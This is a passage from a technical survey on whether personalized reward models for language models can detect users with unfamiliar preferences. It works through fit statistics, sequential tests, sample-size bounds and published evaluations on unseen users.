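For example, suppose the reward is the sum of a part that all users share, such as general quality, and a part that depends on the user's own weight on brevity. The two answers in each pair differ in length by one unit. The shorter answer scores 1 higher on quality in half the pairs, and the longer answer scores 1 higher in the rest. For a user with a brevity weight of 1, the predicted reward difference is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second, and the correction removes 30% of the variance. Without the correction, a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary users flags about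 2.5% and misses more of the unusual ones.

For some personalized reward models, the correction removes everything. In Barreto and colleagues' model, the whole reward is the user's weights multiplied by the features. The best-fitting weights, when they are finite, satisfy

$$\sum_i (X_i - p_i)\,\Delta\phi_i = 0,$$

and since the log-odds are the weights times Δφᵢ, the numerator of l_z is exactly zero for every user. PReF's penalty makes it β‖λ̂‖² instead, which depends only on how long the user's weight vector is. In both models, l_z on the reference set adds nothing to the user's position, so a developer needs held-out choices.

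Encoders don't have this cancellation, but they don't satisfy Snijders's assumptions either. His result covers estimates that maximize the likelihood or converge to those that do as the test gets longer, and a network's output isn't guaranteed to do either. In *Asymptotically Correct Person Fit Z-Statistics for the Rasch Testlet Model*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues mention versions of the correction for several traits estimated jointly, so the number of dimensions is not the main obstacle.

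Even when every examinee fits the model, the corrected statistic can flag slightly too many of them on short tests. In Sinharay's simulations of 12-question tests, versions of the statistic flagged between 1.2% and 1.7% of such examinees at a threshold meant to flag 1%.

Held-out choices have the opposite problem. They can make a known type of user look new, because a position estimated from a few answers is partly wrong. Someone who cares only about warmth has a 12.5% chance of picking the shorter answer in all of their first three choices. PReF then gives this person a brevity weight of 0.88 and predicts that they will pick the shorter answer 71% of the time. If they pick it in only 6 of the next 12 choices, l_z is −1.6, even though they belong to a known type. As with distance, the fair comparison is with known users whose reference sets are the same size.

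### Could another embedding do better?

When an encoder model predicts a user's choices badly, the reward network may be unable to represent that user, or the encoder may have mapped the user to the wrong point in the latent space. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) introduced a score for variational autoencoders that measures the encoder's error. The paper applied it to images, but the same calculation would work for reference sets.

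The method takes one input x and holds the decoder fixed, which is the part of the network that reconstructs the image. It then searches for the mean μ and standard deviation σ that explain this particular input best, starting from the encoder's output. If ℒ is the training objective, the likelihood regret is the improvement:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \max_{\mu,\sigma} \mathcal{L}(x; \mu, \sigma) - \mathcal{L}(x; \mu_{\text{enc}}, \sigma_{\text{enc}}).$$

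An encoder should do nearly as well as the search on inputs like its training data, but worse than the search on unfamiliar ones. Xiao and colleagues trained one autoencoder on pictures of clothing and another on small photographs, then tried to use them to detect other kinds of image. For the results in the table, the search adjusted the whole encoder for each image, which worked slightly better than adjusting only μ and σ.

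| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance in latent space | AUROC, likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Photographs | Handwritten digits | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Photographs | House numbers | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Photographs | Faces | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The distance column shows that distance can mislead. On the model trained on photographs, digits were nearly always closer to the training data than other photographs were. Likelihood regret did not fail this way, though it was mediocre on faces.

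The score would find users whom the encoder places badly, but it can miss users who need a feature that the model doesn't have. Suppose an encoder places two people at the centre, and each has compared eight pairs of answers that differ by one unit in warmth. The first picked the warmer answer seven times. At the centre, the log-likelihood of those choices is 8 × ln 0.5 = −5.5, and the best warmth weight raises it to −3.0. Leaving out the KL term and the spread, the regret is 2.5. The second person is the newcomer, who needs a missing feature and split the pairs four and four. No weight on warmth fits her choices better than zero, so her regret is zero.

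A large regret therefore suggests that refitting might help the user. Predictions that are still poor after refitting are better evidence that no embedding suits the user. But with hundreds of dimensions, only eight comparisons and a KL weight near zero, the search may find an embedding that explains any eight answers. It would be safer to search using some of the user's choices and measure the improvement on others.

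### When a person seems irrational to a robot

Robotics researchers have tested a fit score on people who really did care about something the model lacked. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had a robot arm learn what people wanted from how they moved it. The robot assumes that the probability of a movement ξ is

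$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \kappa) \propto e^{-\kappa\, \theta^\top \Phi(\xi)},$$

where Φ lists the costs the robot knows about, θ holds the person's weights on them, and κ is the person's apparent rationality. At κ = 0 the person moves the arm at random, and a very large κ means that they always choose the cheapest movement. Most methods fix κ in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with θ, on the reasoning that someone pursuing an unknown goal will look irrational under every θ the robot can consider.

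Doubling κ and halving θ changes nothing, so the length of θ is fixed at 1. In a preference model, κ would then be the length of the user's weight vector. The known types in the running example have a κ of 2. The newcomer has a κ of 0 when it lies at the centre, or 1.4 when answers with citations are usually longer. A detector based on low κ flags users near the centre, whom Mahalanobis distance treats as the most typical.

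In the first experiments, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included speed, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

- When people had to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with a high κ.
- When they had to keep it away from their own body, which the robot had no feature for, the estimates spread over all the weights at the lowest values of κ.
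- From a different starting position, some people who avoided their own body also stayed clear of the laptop. The robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what they cared about.
- When they had to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, while the robot's definition favoured going down at once. Single demonstrations looked noisy, though the feature was a known one. All 12 together gave the right answer.

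Another 12 people each corrected the moving arm with a single push. For pushes, the method compares the person's effort with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Apparent rationality was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person was correcting (F(1, 521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017).

A final study with 12 participants used the estimate during learning, so that the robot learned less from pushes it couldn't explain. When the feature was missing, this robot ended up significantly closer than one with a fixed κ to the behaviour participants were trying to teach (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two did about equally well.

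These small studies used one robot arm and a few features, but they show the contrast between known and missing features that a novelty detector needs. This contrast may be weaker for reward models. Someone who grabs a robot's arm obviously wants something, so apparent randomness suggests a missing feature. But when a user's choices between two answers look random, the user may not mind which one they get.

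### When nothing can be surprising

At the centre of the latent space, the model gives both responses in every pair a 50% chance, so the newcomer's choices can't contradict it. Each choice adds ln 0.5 to ℓ whichever response she picks. ℓ therefore always equals its expected value and has zero variance, which makes l_z 0/0.

The raw log loss, which lacks l_z's adjustment for the loss expected under the model, does flag her. It averages 0.69 per choice for her, compared with 0.37 for a known type on pairs that differ in the feature that type cares about. But it is just as high for a random clicker, a person with no strong views, and someone who likes short answers and is comparing two of equal length.

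She can also go undetected when the model's predictions are confident. In the example that gave an l_z of −2.6, the test pairs broke the usual link between citations and length. Suppose the developer instead uses 100 pairs like those in her reference set, with the citing answer longer in 90 of them. She picks the longer answer in about 79 of the 90 and about 1 of the other 10. The total of 80 out of 100 matches the model's prediction, so l_z is close to zero. Only the pattern of the errors would reveal her, and l_z doesn't capture it because it is a total over all the pairs.

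This happens whenever a model with free weights has a long history to fit. On new pairs of the same kind, its errors cancel out in the sum that l_z uses, just as they do in the reference set. The people who avoided both their own body and the laptop misled the robot for a similar reason. Errors are easier to detect in restricted models. LoRe can only describe its user who likes long answers as someone who likes warmth, so that user's choices on ordinary warmth pairs will contradict its predictions.

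The held-out questions therefore need to separate features of responses that usually occur together. This is easy for known features such as citations and length. For an unknown taste, a developer can only vary the pairs of responses widely, for instance by using several language models and asking about several topics. Bobu and colleagues similarly conclude that the more varied a robot's input is, the harder it is for one wrong hypothesis to explain all of it.

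### Careless or unfamiliar?

A low l_z shows that the model predicts someone's choices poorly, but not why. If the model had placed someone who clicks at random at the newcomer's position, that person would also match about 6 of the 12 predictions and get the same −2.6. Psychologists use person-fit statistics such as l_z to find both careless survey answers and patients whose symptoms are genuinely atypical. Sinharay advises investigators of exam fraud to look at other evidence too, such as seating charts and interviews, rather than rely on these statistics alone.

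Poddar and colleagues designed their label-flipping test to imitate people with familiar preferences who don't always answer as the training users did. VPL still outperformed the baselines when a quarter of the reference answers were flipped, but only matched the shared model when half were. Longer reference sets made VPL more robust.

The result shows that a few careless answers need not ruin a user's embedding for prediction. But it doesn't show that VPL can tell careless users from users with new tastes, because the test included no users with new tastes. A real careless user would also answer the held-out questions carelessly. If a quarter of those answers are flipped, even a model that predicts the person's true preferences perfectly will match only 75% of them.

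Unlike the other kind of user, an unfamiliar one is predictable in principle. The table shows this for pairs of answers that differ in length by one unit. In each pair, one answer cites sources, and that answer is the longer one half the time. All tastes have a weight of 2.

| User | Best accuracy from length alone | Best accuracy with citations added | Same pick when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
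| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Likes long answers, a quarter of picks flipped | 69% | 69% | 57% |
| Likes long answers | 88% | 88% | 79% |
| Cares only about citations | 50% | 88% | 79% |

The last column suggests the simpler remedy of repeating some questions. The developer can check whether the user's answers agree without knowing what the user cares about. With 12 repeated pairs, a rule that requires at least 9 matching answers passes 77% of citation-lovers and 7% of random clickers. The two responses should swap places the second time, or someone who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent. The repeats should also be far enough apart that people don't remember their first answer. Agreement is only informative on pairs where the user has a clear preference, since an honest person with no preference between the responses will also look random.

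The other remedy is to fit a freer model to this one user and check whether it predicts held-out choices better than the embedding does. This could be a logistic regression on the language model's vectors, or on extra features such as citations, formatting and vocabulary. If it does predict better, the user's choices follow a rule that the embedding doesn't capture. On the pairs in the table, a model that already had the newcomer's citation weight would gain 0.33 in log-likelihood per choice over guessing. After 20 choices, the odds in its favor would be about 700 to 1.

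The comparison has to use choices that neither model was trained on, because a more flexible model always fits the training choices at least as well as a less flexible one. Xiao and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they let the search adjust the decoder as well as the encoder. The network could then fit any image, familiar or not, and the AUROC for detecting house numbers fell from 0.88 to 0.20.

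A freer model also needs more data than one user may provide. Bobu and colleagues propose switching to a richer set of hypotheses when apparent rationality is low under all the current ones, but they left this for future work and noted that it would take more data and computation. They also warn that in a rich set some wrong hypothesis may explain the input fairly well, so that a missing feature passes for slight noise. A freer model that fails to win is weak evidence of carelessness, since it may not have found the rule yet. (How many choices it would need is a separate calculation.)

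Other users can supply some of the missing data. Two people who care only about citations make the same pick on 79% of these pairs, even though neither follows the model's predictions, while two people clicking at random agree on half. A developer could ask everyone with a low fit score the same questions and look for groups whose answers match. This wouldn't help with the first user of a new kind, because there would be no similar user to compare them with.

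## How many interactions does detection need?

In the best case, a fit score needs about a dozen choices to reveal a novel user, on top of the choices that place the user in the latent space. On real preference data, the number is probably closer to 50 or 100, because current models predict even ordinary users' choices only slightly better than chance. Published systems mostly use 2 to 30 choices per new user.

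### The evidence in one choice

Suppose a known user's choices match the model's predictions 80% of the time, and a novel user's match only half the time. Each match multiplies the odds that the user is novel by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. In natural logarithms, a match subtracts 0.47 nats from the log odds and a mismatch adds 0.92. A novel user produces both equally often, so the log odds rise by an average of 0.22 nats per choice. A rise of 0.69 nats doubles the odds.

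Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which dates from the 1940s, turns this total into a decision. The developer updates the total after every choice and stops when it crosses one of two limits:

$$\text{flag the user at } \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{accept the user as known at } \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha},$$

where α is the false-alarm rate and β is the share of novel users that the test misses. With both at 5%, the limits are +2.94 and −2.94, or odds of 19 to 1 either way. A novel user reaches the upper limit 95% of the time and the lower one 5% of the time, so the average final total is 2.65. Dividing by 0.22 gives about 12 choices. A false-alarm rate of 1% raises the upper limit to 4.55 and the average to about 19 choices. If only one question in five is informative, the test with 5% errors takes about 60.

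Wald's formula slightly underestimates the number of choices needed, because the total moves in jumps and usually overshoots the limit. An exact calculation gives about 14 choices rather than the formula's 12, with error rates of 3% to 4%. A test with a fixed number of choices would need 28 to keep both error rates below 5%. The sequential test also accounts for repeated checking, whereas checking l_z against a fixed threshold after every choice would cause far more false alarms than intended.

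The number of interactions needed depends heavily on how well the model predicts known users. The table uses published accuracies for new users, with the assumptions that every prediction has equal confidence and that a novel user matches half of the predictions.

| Model and data | Accuracy for new users | Nats per choice | Average choices, 5% errors | Average choices, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
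| VRF, PRISM | 61.6% | 0.028 | 96 | 151 |
| Reward features, simulated users, 10 examples | about 70% | 0.087 | 30 | 48 |
| Worked example | 80% | 0.22 | 12 | 19 |
| VRF, PersonalLLM (most diverse) | 95.1% | 0.84 | 3 | 5 |

The PRISM row somewhat overestimates the number of choices needed. Some of VRF's predictions are more confident than others, and a few confident predictions provide more evidence than many weak ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports a log loss of 0.635, which accounts for these differences in confidence. That is 0.058 nats better than guessing, which would bring the average down to about 45 choices.

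The PersonalLLM row greatly underestimates how many choices detection needs. The simulated users agree about most pairs, so a model without personalization already predicts 90.5% of their choices. A novel user who shares those common preferences would match the personalized model's predictions perhaps 90.5% of the time, rather than 50%. That would cut the evidence per choice from 0.84 to 0.018 nats and raise the average number of choices needed from 3 to about 150.

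### Why these counts are a minimum

Wald's test needs the fewest choices on average of any test with the same error rates, but only when the developer knows exactly how a novel user behaves. The calculation above assumes that a novel user's choices match half the predictions.

If this assumption is wrong and a user matches 65% of the predictions, the total rises by an average of only 0.015 per choice, so it fluctuates between the limits. The test then flags the user only a little more than half the time and takes almost twice as long to decide.

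The developer can instead treat every matching rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for a novel user. If a user matches exactly half the predictions, the odds that the user is novel then pass 19 to 1 after 20 choices, compared with 14 if the developer had known the rate.

Finding out what the user does care about takes longer still. At 0.33 nats per choice, a model that already had the newcomer's citation weight would reach odds of 19 to 1 over guessing after about 9 choices. If the developer has to search 1,000 candidate rules, some will match the user's choices by luck. Allowing for this adds ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, for a total of about 30 choices. The search succeeds only if the 1,000 rules include one about citations.

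### Fitting uses up choices

These counts cover only the choices that test a prediction. Before it can make a prediction, the model needs other choices to determine the user's weights, and those provide little or no evidence that the weights are wrong.

Thomas Cover worked out the relevant count in 1965. Suppose a model has d free weights and the user makes n comparisons. The comparisons are in general position if any d of their feature differences are linearly independent. The number of answer patterns that some set of weights fits perfectly is then

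$$C(n, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

For n up to d, this count is 2ⁿ, or every possible pattern. At n = 2d, it is exactly half of them. For example, with two weights, one for brevity and one for warmth, each of the 4 possible patterns of answers to two comparisons fits some setting of the weights. With four comparisons, 8 of the 16 possible patterns do.

The next table gives the share for two realistic sizes. Shenfeld and colleagues found that using more than six basis rewards improved PReF little on PRISM, and Barreto and colleagues used 32 features in several of their experiments.

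| Free weights | Comparisons | Answer patterns that some weights fit perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 100% |
| 6 | 10 | 75% |
| 6 | 15 | 21% |
| 6 | 20 | 3% |
| 32 | 30 | 100% |
| 32 | 50 | 98% |
| 32 | 64 | 50% |

If someone clicks at random on ten comparisons, there is a 75% chance that six weights can fit their answers perfectly. With 32 features, a perfect fit to 30 examples is possible whatever the user answers, and Barreto and colleagues found that their model adapts well with 30 examples. When comparisons are not in general position, the weights can fit fewer patterns of answers. For example, if 20 pairs differ only in length, a brevity weight can fit only two patterns, always choosing the shorter response or always choosing the longer one.

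PReF's penalty on large weights makes the fit less confident, but it doesn't add evidence about the user. Suppose eight comparisons each test a different one of eight features, by one unit. Without a penalty, the weights grow without limit and the fitted probabilities approach 100%. With a penalty of β = 1, each weight is 0.40 or −0.40, and the model gives each choice the user made a probability of 60%. The log loss is the same for all 256 possible answer patterns, so it can't distinguish one user from another.

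When several comparisons test the same feature, a penalty reduces the model's freedom to fit them. Statisticians measure that freedom with the effective number of weights. For the user who picked the shorter answer three times, the effective number is about 0.4 instead of 1.

The penalty also makes later tests less informative. With the penalty, the model gives this user a 71% chance of picking the shorter option next, when the true chance is 88%. As a result, a test to distinguish this user from someone indifferent to length takes about 28 choices on average instead of about 6.

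Constraining the weights rules out more patterns. If a LoRe model has two basis rewards, a user's weights are w and 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1. As w rises from 0 to 1, the predicted choice in each comparison can switch at most once. Eight comparisons therefore allow at most 9 of the 256 patterns, compared with 16 for two free weights. With eight bases and nine comparisons the limit is 502 of 512, so in larger models the constraint alone may rule out few patterns. But if all the basis rewards favour the same response in a pair, a user who picks the other response makes a choice that no allowed weights can predict, however many bases the model has.

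Encoder models don't fit weights to a new user, so Cover's count doesn't apply to them directly. They still need a reference set of the user's choices, and a fair test needs choices outside that set. With six free weights, a reasonable plan might use 15 comparisons to place a user and at least 14 more to test the result. Shenfeld and colleagues' study with human volunteers used a similar split, with 15 comparisons to fit each person's weights and 15 to evaluate them. That evaluation compared personalized answers with GPT-4o's and did not look for new kinds of user.

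### How many choices systems have

Poddar and colleagues imagine a deployed system in which each user answers between 2 and 8 questions from a fixed survey. If all eight answers could be used to test predictions already made with 80% confidence, flagging users with four or fewer answers that match the predictions would catch 64% of novel users and wrongly flag 5.6% of known ones. If four answers are used to place the user in the latent space, only four are left for testing. Flagging users with at most one match would then catch 31% of novel users and wrongly flag 2.7% of known ones.

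The VRF experiments use reference sets of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 comparisons for new PRISM users. According to the VRF paper, PRISM users have 5.7 conversations on average. A conversation can contain more than one comparison, and one user in the case study has 19 comparisons, but even 19 is far fewer than detection requires. At 0.058 nats of evidence per choice, ten choices would less than double the odds that a user is novel.

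Some methods use more answers, such as PReF, which aims for 10 to 20. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 20 comparisons from a new user were enough to match the model's accuracy on its training users. That test used a version of the TL;DR data in which one group prefers longer summaries and the other shorter ones, so the model only has to place the user in one of two known groups. In simulations where users mix several prototypes, the method needed about 40 comparisons.

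All these numbers measure how quickly a model learns to predict familiar tastes. To detect unfamiliar ones, a developer has to keep collecting choices after prediction accuracy levels off.

### What the theoretical bounds cover

Two of these papers prove how much data personalization needs, but their guarantees concern users from the same population as the training users.

Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its expected loss on the population. Suppose m raters, drawn at random from the population, each judge n pairs. If the loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then for a fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

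$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance of the loss within a rater's choices, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss between raters. Suppose these are 0.04 and 0.01, and δ is 5%. With 100 raters and 10 comparisons each, the bound is 0.047. Unlimited comparisons from the same 100 raters lower it only to 0.042, but 1,000 raters with one comparison each lower it to 0.020. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a separately drawn rater, though Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be feasible.

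Following this advice exactly would make detection harder, because a developer needs known users with long histories to learn what fit scores are normal, and a dataset with one comparison per rater has no such users. The bound also describes an average over the population, which, like average calibration, can hide a complete failure on rare novel users.

Chen and colleagues study a new user's own data more directly. For a simplified version of PAL with a linear mapping, they bound the excess loss on new users, compared with the best possible shared model and perfectly chosen weights. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is

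$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}},$$

where D is the number of embedding dimensions, K the number of prototypes, N the number of training users and m now the number of comparisons each user supplies. More training users reduce the error from the shared part of the model, and more comparisons from the new user reduce the error in that person's weights. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to K. This is an advantage when K is much smaller than D, but it doesn't mean that K comparisons are enough. Halving the last term takes four times as many.

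The theorem assumes that training users and new users come from the same distribution. It guarantees that the fitted weights become nearly as good as the best available ones, but for the newcomer who cares only about citations, even the best available weights may predict no better than chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL with fixed prototypes will not generalize to users outside the prototypes' convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages.

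Even so, a bound like this is useful for detection because it gives a rough idea of how the error from having too few choices shrinks as more are collected. If predictions for a user stay poor after that error should have become small, the model is a more likely cause.

### Choosing questions that place a user

Asking better questions can reduce the number of choices a developer needs from each user. VPL and PReF both do this, but they choose questions that help locate a user in the latent space, not questions that test whether any point in the space fits that user.

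VPL's method samples many small batches of questions from a dataset and runs the encoder on every possible pattern of answers to each batch, which is 4 patterns for two questions and 256 for eight. It then keeps the batch whose answers would, on average, most reduce uncertainty about the embedding. This selection happens once, after training, and every new user answers the same questions, usually two to four. In the simulated control tasks, the method needed about two questions instead of eight according to the paper's appendix, or half as many according to its main text. Poddar and colleagues did not test the method on language models.

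After each answer, PReF refits the user's weights, recalculates the confidence ellipse and finds the direction in which the ellipse is widest. For the next question, it generates two responses whose basis rewards differ in that direction. After three questions about length, for example, it asks about warmth. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones.

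Both methods select questions whose answers the model can't yet predict. But a fit score needs questions whose answers the model can predict, because an answer can contradict the model only if the model predicted a different one.

### Questions on which everyone agrees

Suppose everyone in the running example, including the newcomer, also gives accuracy a weight of 2. The newcomer still gives citations a weight of 2 and has no preference about length or warmth. The table shows how much information, in nats, each of three questions provides. In each question, the answers differ by one unit on the features mentioned and are otherwise equal.

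| Question | Places a user among the four types | Detects the newcomer before placement | Detects her after the model places her with the short-answer type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter or longer | 0.16 | 0 | 0.43 |
| More accurate or less accurate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| More accurate without sources or less accurate with them | 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

All four types pick the more accurate answer 88% of the time in the last two questions, so neither question helps to place a user, and a method that maximizes information about the embedding would never select them. But when the less accurate answer has sources, the newcomer's two preferences cancel out and she picks each answer half the time. About six such questions would be enough on average to detect her with error rates of 5%. They work even if the model has placed her at the centre of the latent space, where her answers to questions about length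 and warmth can't contradict that placement.

Agreement among known users isn't enough to make a question useful, as the question with no sources shows. It tests accuracy alone, which the newcomer values like everyone else, so the newcomer's answer confirms only that shared preference. A useful question makes users choose between something all known users want and something that only a new kind of user might want more.

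Poddar and colleagues' Pets data shows how much a consensus question can add. Its reference sets contain only dog-against-cat pairs, the one comparison on which the two types of user disagree. No number of these pairs would reveal a new kind of user who differs from the known types only in preferring rabbits to birds. But if known users choose birds over rabbits 95% of the time, and the new kind chooses rabbits 95% of the time, a single choice of rabbits multiplies the odds that a user is of the new kind by 19.

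The same researchers left out pairs on which all users agreed from their UltraFeedback data because they wanted the model to learn from disagreements. They describe such pairs as uninformative about the user distribution, which is correct for telling the training users apart. Barreto and colleagues similarly removed pairs with little disagreement when they used existing reward models as stand-ins for users. Such data contains few or no consensus pairs, so a model trained on it may predict them unreliably. Before using consensus pairs as probes, a developer would need to put them back and retrain.

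### A mixed question set

A practical survey could combine both kinds of question in three steps.

1. Ask four questions chosen to place the user among the known types.
2. Ask twelve consensus questions, two for each of six extra features, such as sources, humour, tables, worked examples, expressions of doubt and a personal tone. In each pair, the answer that known users prefer lacks the extra feature and the other answer has it.
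3. If the user goes against the consensus on either question about a feature, ask more questions about that feature.

To find suitable pairs, the developer can compute the model's prediction on each pair for every training user and keep the pairs where it confidently predicts the same choice for nearly all of them. In VRF, these are pairs with a large average reward difference and little disagreement between the bases. Known users should then answer the same questions, to check that real people agree as the model predicts. The developer should also score a new user's answers before adding them to the reference set. Otherwise, a model with free weights may fit them by lowering the user's weight on accuracy, and they will no longer look unusual.

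In the example, the newcomer goes against the consensus on at least one of the two questions about sources 75% of the time. A known user does so on a given feature 22% of the time, and so gets follow-up questions on one or two of the six features. Looking at six features gives six chances of a false alarm, and correcting for this takes another ln 6 = 1.8 nats of evidence, or about four more questions. Detecting the newcomer therefore takes around ten questions about sources instead of six.

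Her survey then takes about 24 questions: the 4 that place her, the 12 initial probes and 8 more about sources. That is three times as long as VPL's longest survey, and it works only because sources happened to be one of the six features. People who click at random would also fail the consensus questions, so anyone the survey flags still needs a few repeated questions to check for consistency.

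## What have experiments with unseen users tested?

Nearly all experiments with unseen users have tested whether a model can predict the choices of new people whose tastes were already common in the training data. No published study seems to have withheld a whole type of user from training and then measured whether that type can be detected in the embedding, at least among preprints from 2025 and 2026.

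*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses Mahalanobis distance in a reward model's latent space to detect reward-hacked responses, which score highly without being good. These responses lie far from the ones the language model gave before reinforcement learning. The paper studied responses rather than users, so it doesn't show that an unusual user would also lie far from other users.

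### A test that withheld whole types

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*. Their simulated users each choose according to one objective in a control task. In the first task, a robot arm can reach for any of four goals. In the second, a car can drive fast, keep to the right-hand lane or avoid collisions. They trained reward models on every type of user but one, gave each model 30 choices from the missing type, and measured how well it predicted that type's other choices. They compared VPL with their own method, Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L). The table shows the version of P3L that, like VPL, uses choices grouped by user.

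| Type | VPL, type in training | VPL, type withheld | P3L, type in training | P3L, type withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, goal 1 | 27% | 36% | 96% | 100% |
| Arm, goal 2 | 71% | 33% | 93% | 100% |
| Arm, goal 3 | 53% | 0% | 87% | 100% |
| Arm, goal 4 | 57% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Car, speed | 73% | 0% | 92% | 68% |
| Car, right lane | 77% | 68% | 79% | 92% |
| Car, no collisions | 49% | 60% | 84% | 84% |

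VPL's average accuracy falls from 52% to 42% on the arm and from 67% to 43% on the car when user types are withheld from training, but these drops don't clearly show a failure on new types. VPL did better on three of the seven types when they were missing from training, and it was slightly worse than a single shared reward even on the types it had seen. For three of the four withheld arm goals, all five training runs gave exactly the same accuracy, which could happen if the model ignores the user's choices and always favours the same goals. The test sets were also small, with 15 choices for the arm and 10 for the car.

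Kalra and colleagues did not try to detect the withheld users. Judging by the table, a fit score would have flagged the user with goal 3 almost immediately, because every prediction for that user was wrong. It would have missed the user with goal 4, for whom the predictions were all correct.

P3L did well partly because it learns features from the recorded movements themselves as well as from preferences. It first trains a network on the movements by hiding parts of them, so the network can represent aspects of a movement that no training user cares about. It then finds the main directions in which chosen and rejected movements differ, and keeps both the positive and the negative version of each. Training on users who prefer reaching right can therefore already give the model a direction for someone who prefers reaching left. This makes at least some of the withheld arm users more like opposites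 of known types than like the newcomer who cares only about citations.

P3L also discards a possible novelty score. It averages the log-likelihood of the user's choices under each direction, then uses a softmax to turn these averages into weights. If no direction predicts the user's choices better than chance, every average is about −0.69 or lower, but the softmax hides this, as it does in VRF. The highest average, computed on held-out choices, could serve as a fit score.

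### Who the unseen users were

Most other evaluations hold out people, not types. The table classifies them by what was new about the test users.

| Evaluation | Test users | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| VPL and SPL on UltraFeedback | New sets of choices from the two or four training types | The questions answered |
| VRF on PersonalLLM | 1,000 of 2,000 simulated users | The person, with tastes from the same distribution |
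| VRF on TL;DR | 20 of 40 annotators | The person |
| VRF on PRISM | 623 of 1,246 crowdworkers | The person |
| PAL on TL;DR | New members of the two length groups | The person |
| *One Adapts to Any* | Half of the annotators in each dataset | The person |
| Reward features | 500 simulated users with likes and dislikes over 13 features | Often the mixture of tastes |
| P3L on control tasks | Every user of one type | The type, though sometimes the opposite of a known one |

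In their UltraFeedback tests, Poddar and colleagues simulate each type of user by always choosing the response with the higher score on one of the dataset's criteria, such as helpfulness. Kim and Kim simulate users the same way, with the same types in training and evaluation. They use inverted users to help train the encoder, but do not test whether a model can recognize an inverted user as unusual.

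PersonalLLM has more variety on paper. It provides 9,402 prompts with eight responses each, and ten existing reward models score every response. A simulated user is a set of ten weights on those scores, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive weights that add up to 1. A parameter α controls how evenly the weight is spread. The expected sum of the squared weights is

$$\frac{1 + \alpha}{1 + 10\alpha},$$

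which would be 1 if every user followed a single reward model. In the most diverse setting, α is 0.001 and the value is 0.991. The population therefore consists of about ten types, with roughly 100 training users and 100 test users in each. The chance that 1,000 training users include nobody from one of these types is negligible. At α = 0.1 the value is 0.55, so more users have mixed tastes, but all of them still judge responses with the same ten reward models.

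How VRF's experiments build pairs would also complicate a detection test. For each prompt, the VRF paper pairs the response a user scores highest with the one that user scores lowest. Two users can therefore see different responses to the same prompt, so an encoder could distinguish the users by the text as well as by their choices.

When the test users are real people, nobody knows which of them are novel. PRISM, TL;DR and the real conversations used in *SynthesizeMe!* have no labels for user types. A random split might put an unusual person in the test set, but average accuracy alone would not show it. Bose and colleagues define unseen users as "completely new users with unseen preferences", but their definition requires only that the user's data was absent from training. Barreto and colleagues are more explicit about the underlying assumption, noting that the raters may or may not represent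 the users a model will eventually serve.

Some methods go further and rely on new users resembling old ones. *CoPL* (2025) estimates a new user's embedding from those of training users whose predicted preferences match the new user's choices. *P-GenRM* (2026) groups users' preference embeddings with k-means and uses the groups to help with users who have given little feedback. K-means assigns every point to the nearest of k centres, so even a user unlike all the others is placed in a group. *One Adapts to Any* puts special emphasis on users who are hard to fit, but unlike a novel user, a hard-to-fit user in the training data can influence the features that the model learns.

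### What a small gap means

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* gives the most complete comparison of accuracy on seen and unseen users. The PersonalLLM columns report results for the most diverse setting.

| Model | PersonalLLM, seen | PersonalLLM, unseen | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 90.3% | 90.5% | 60.0% | 60.2% |
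| VPL | 86.4% | 86.9% | 59.6% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 88.8% | 89.3% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.4% | 88.6% | 60.4% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.6% | 95.1% | 62.1% | 61.6% |

VRF loses only half a point on unseen users, and it is the only model in the table that clearly beats the shared reward on PersonalLLM. This is good evidence that its encoder can place new people of known types. The test contains practically no users of new types, so the result isn't evidence about them.

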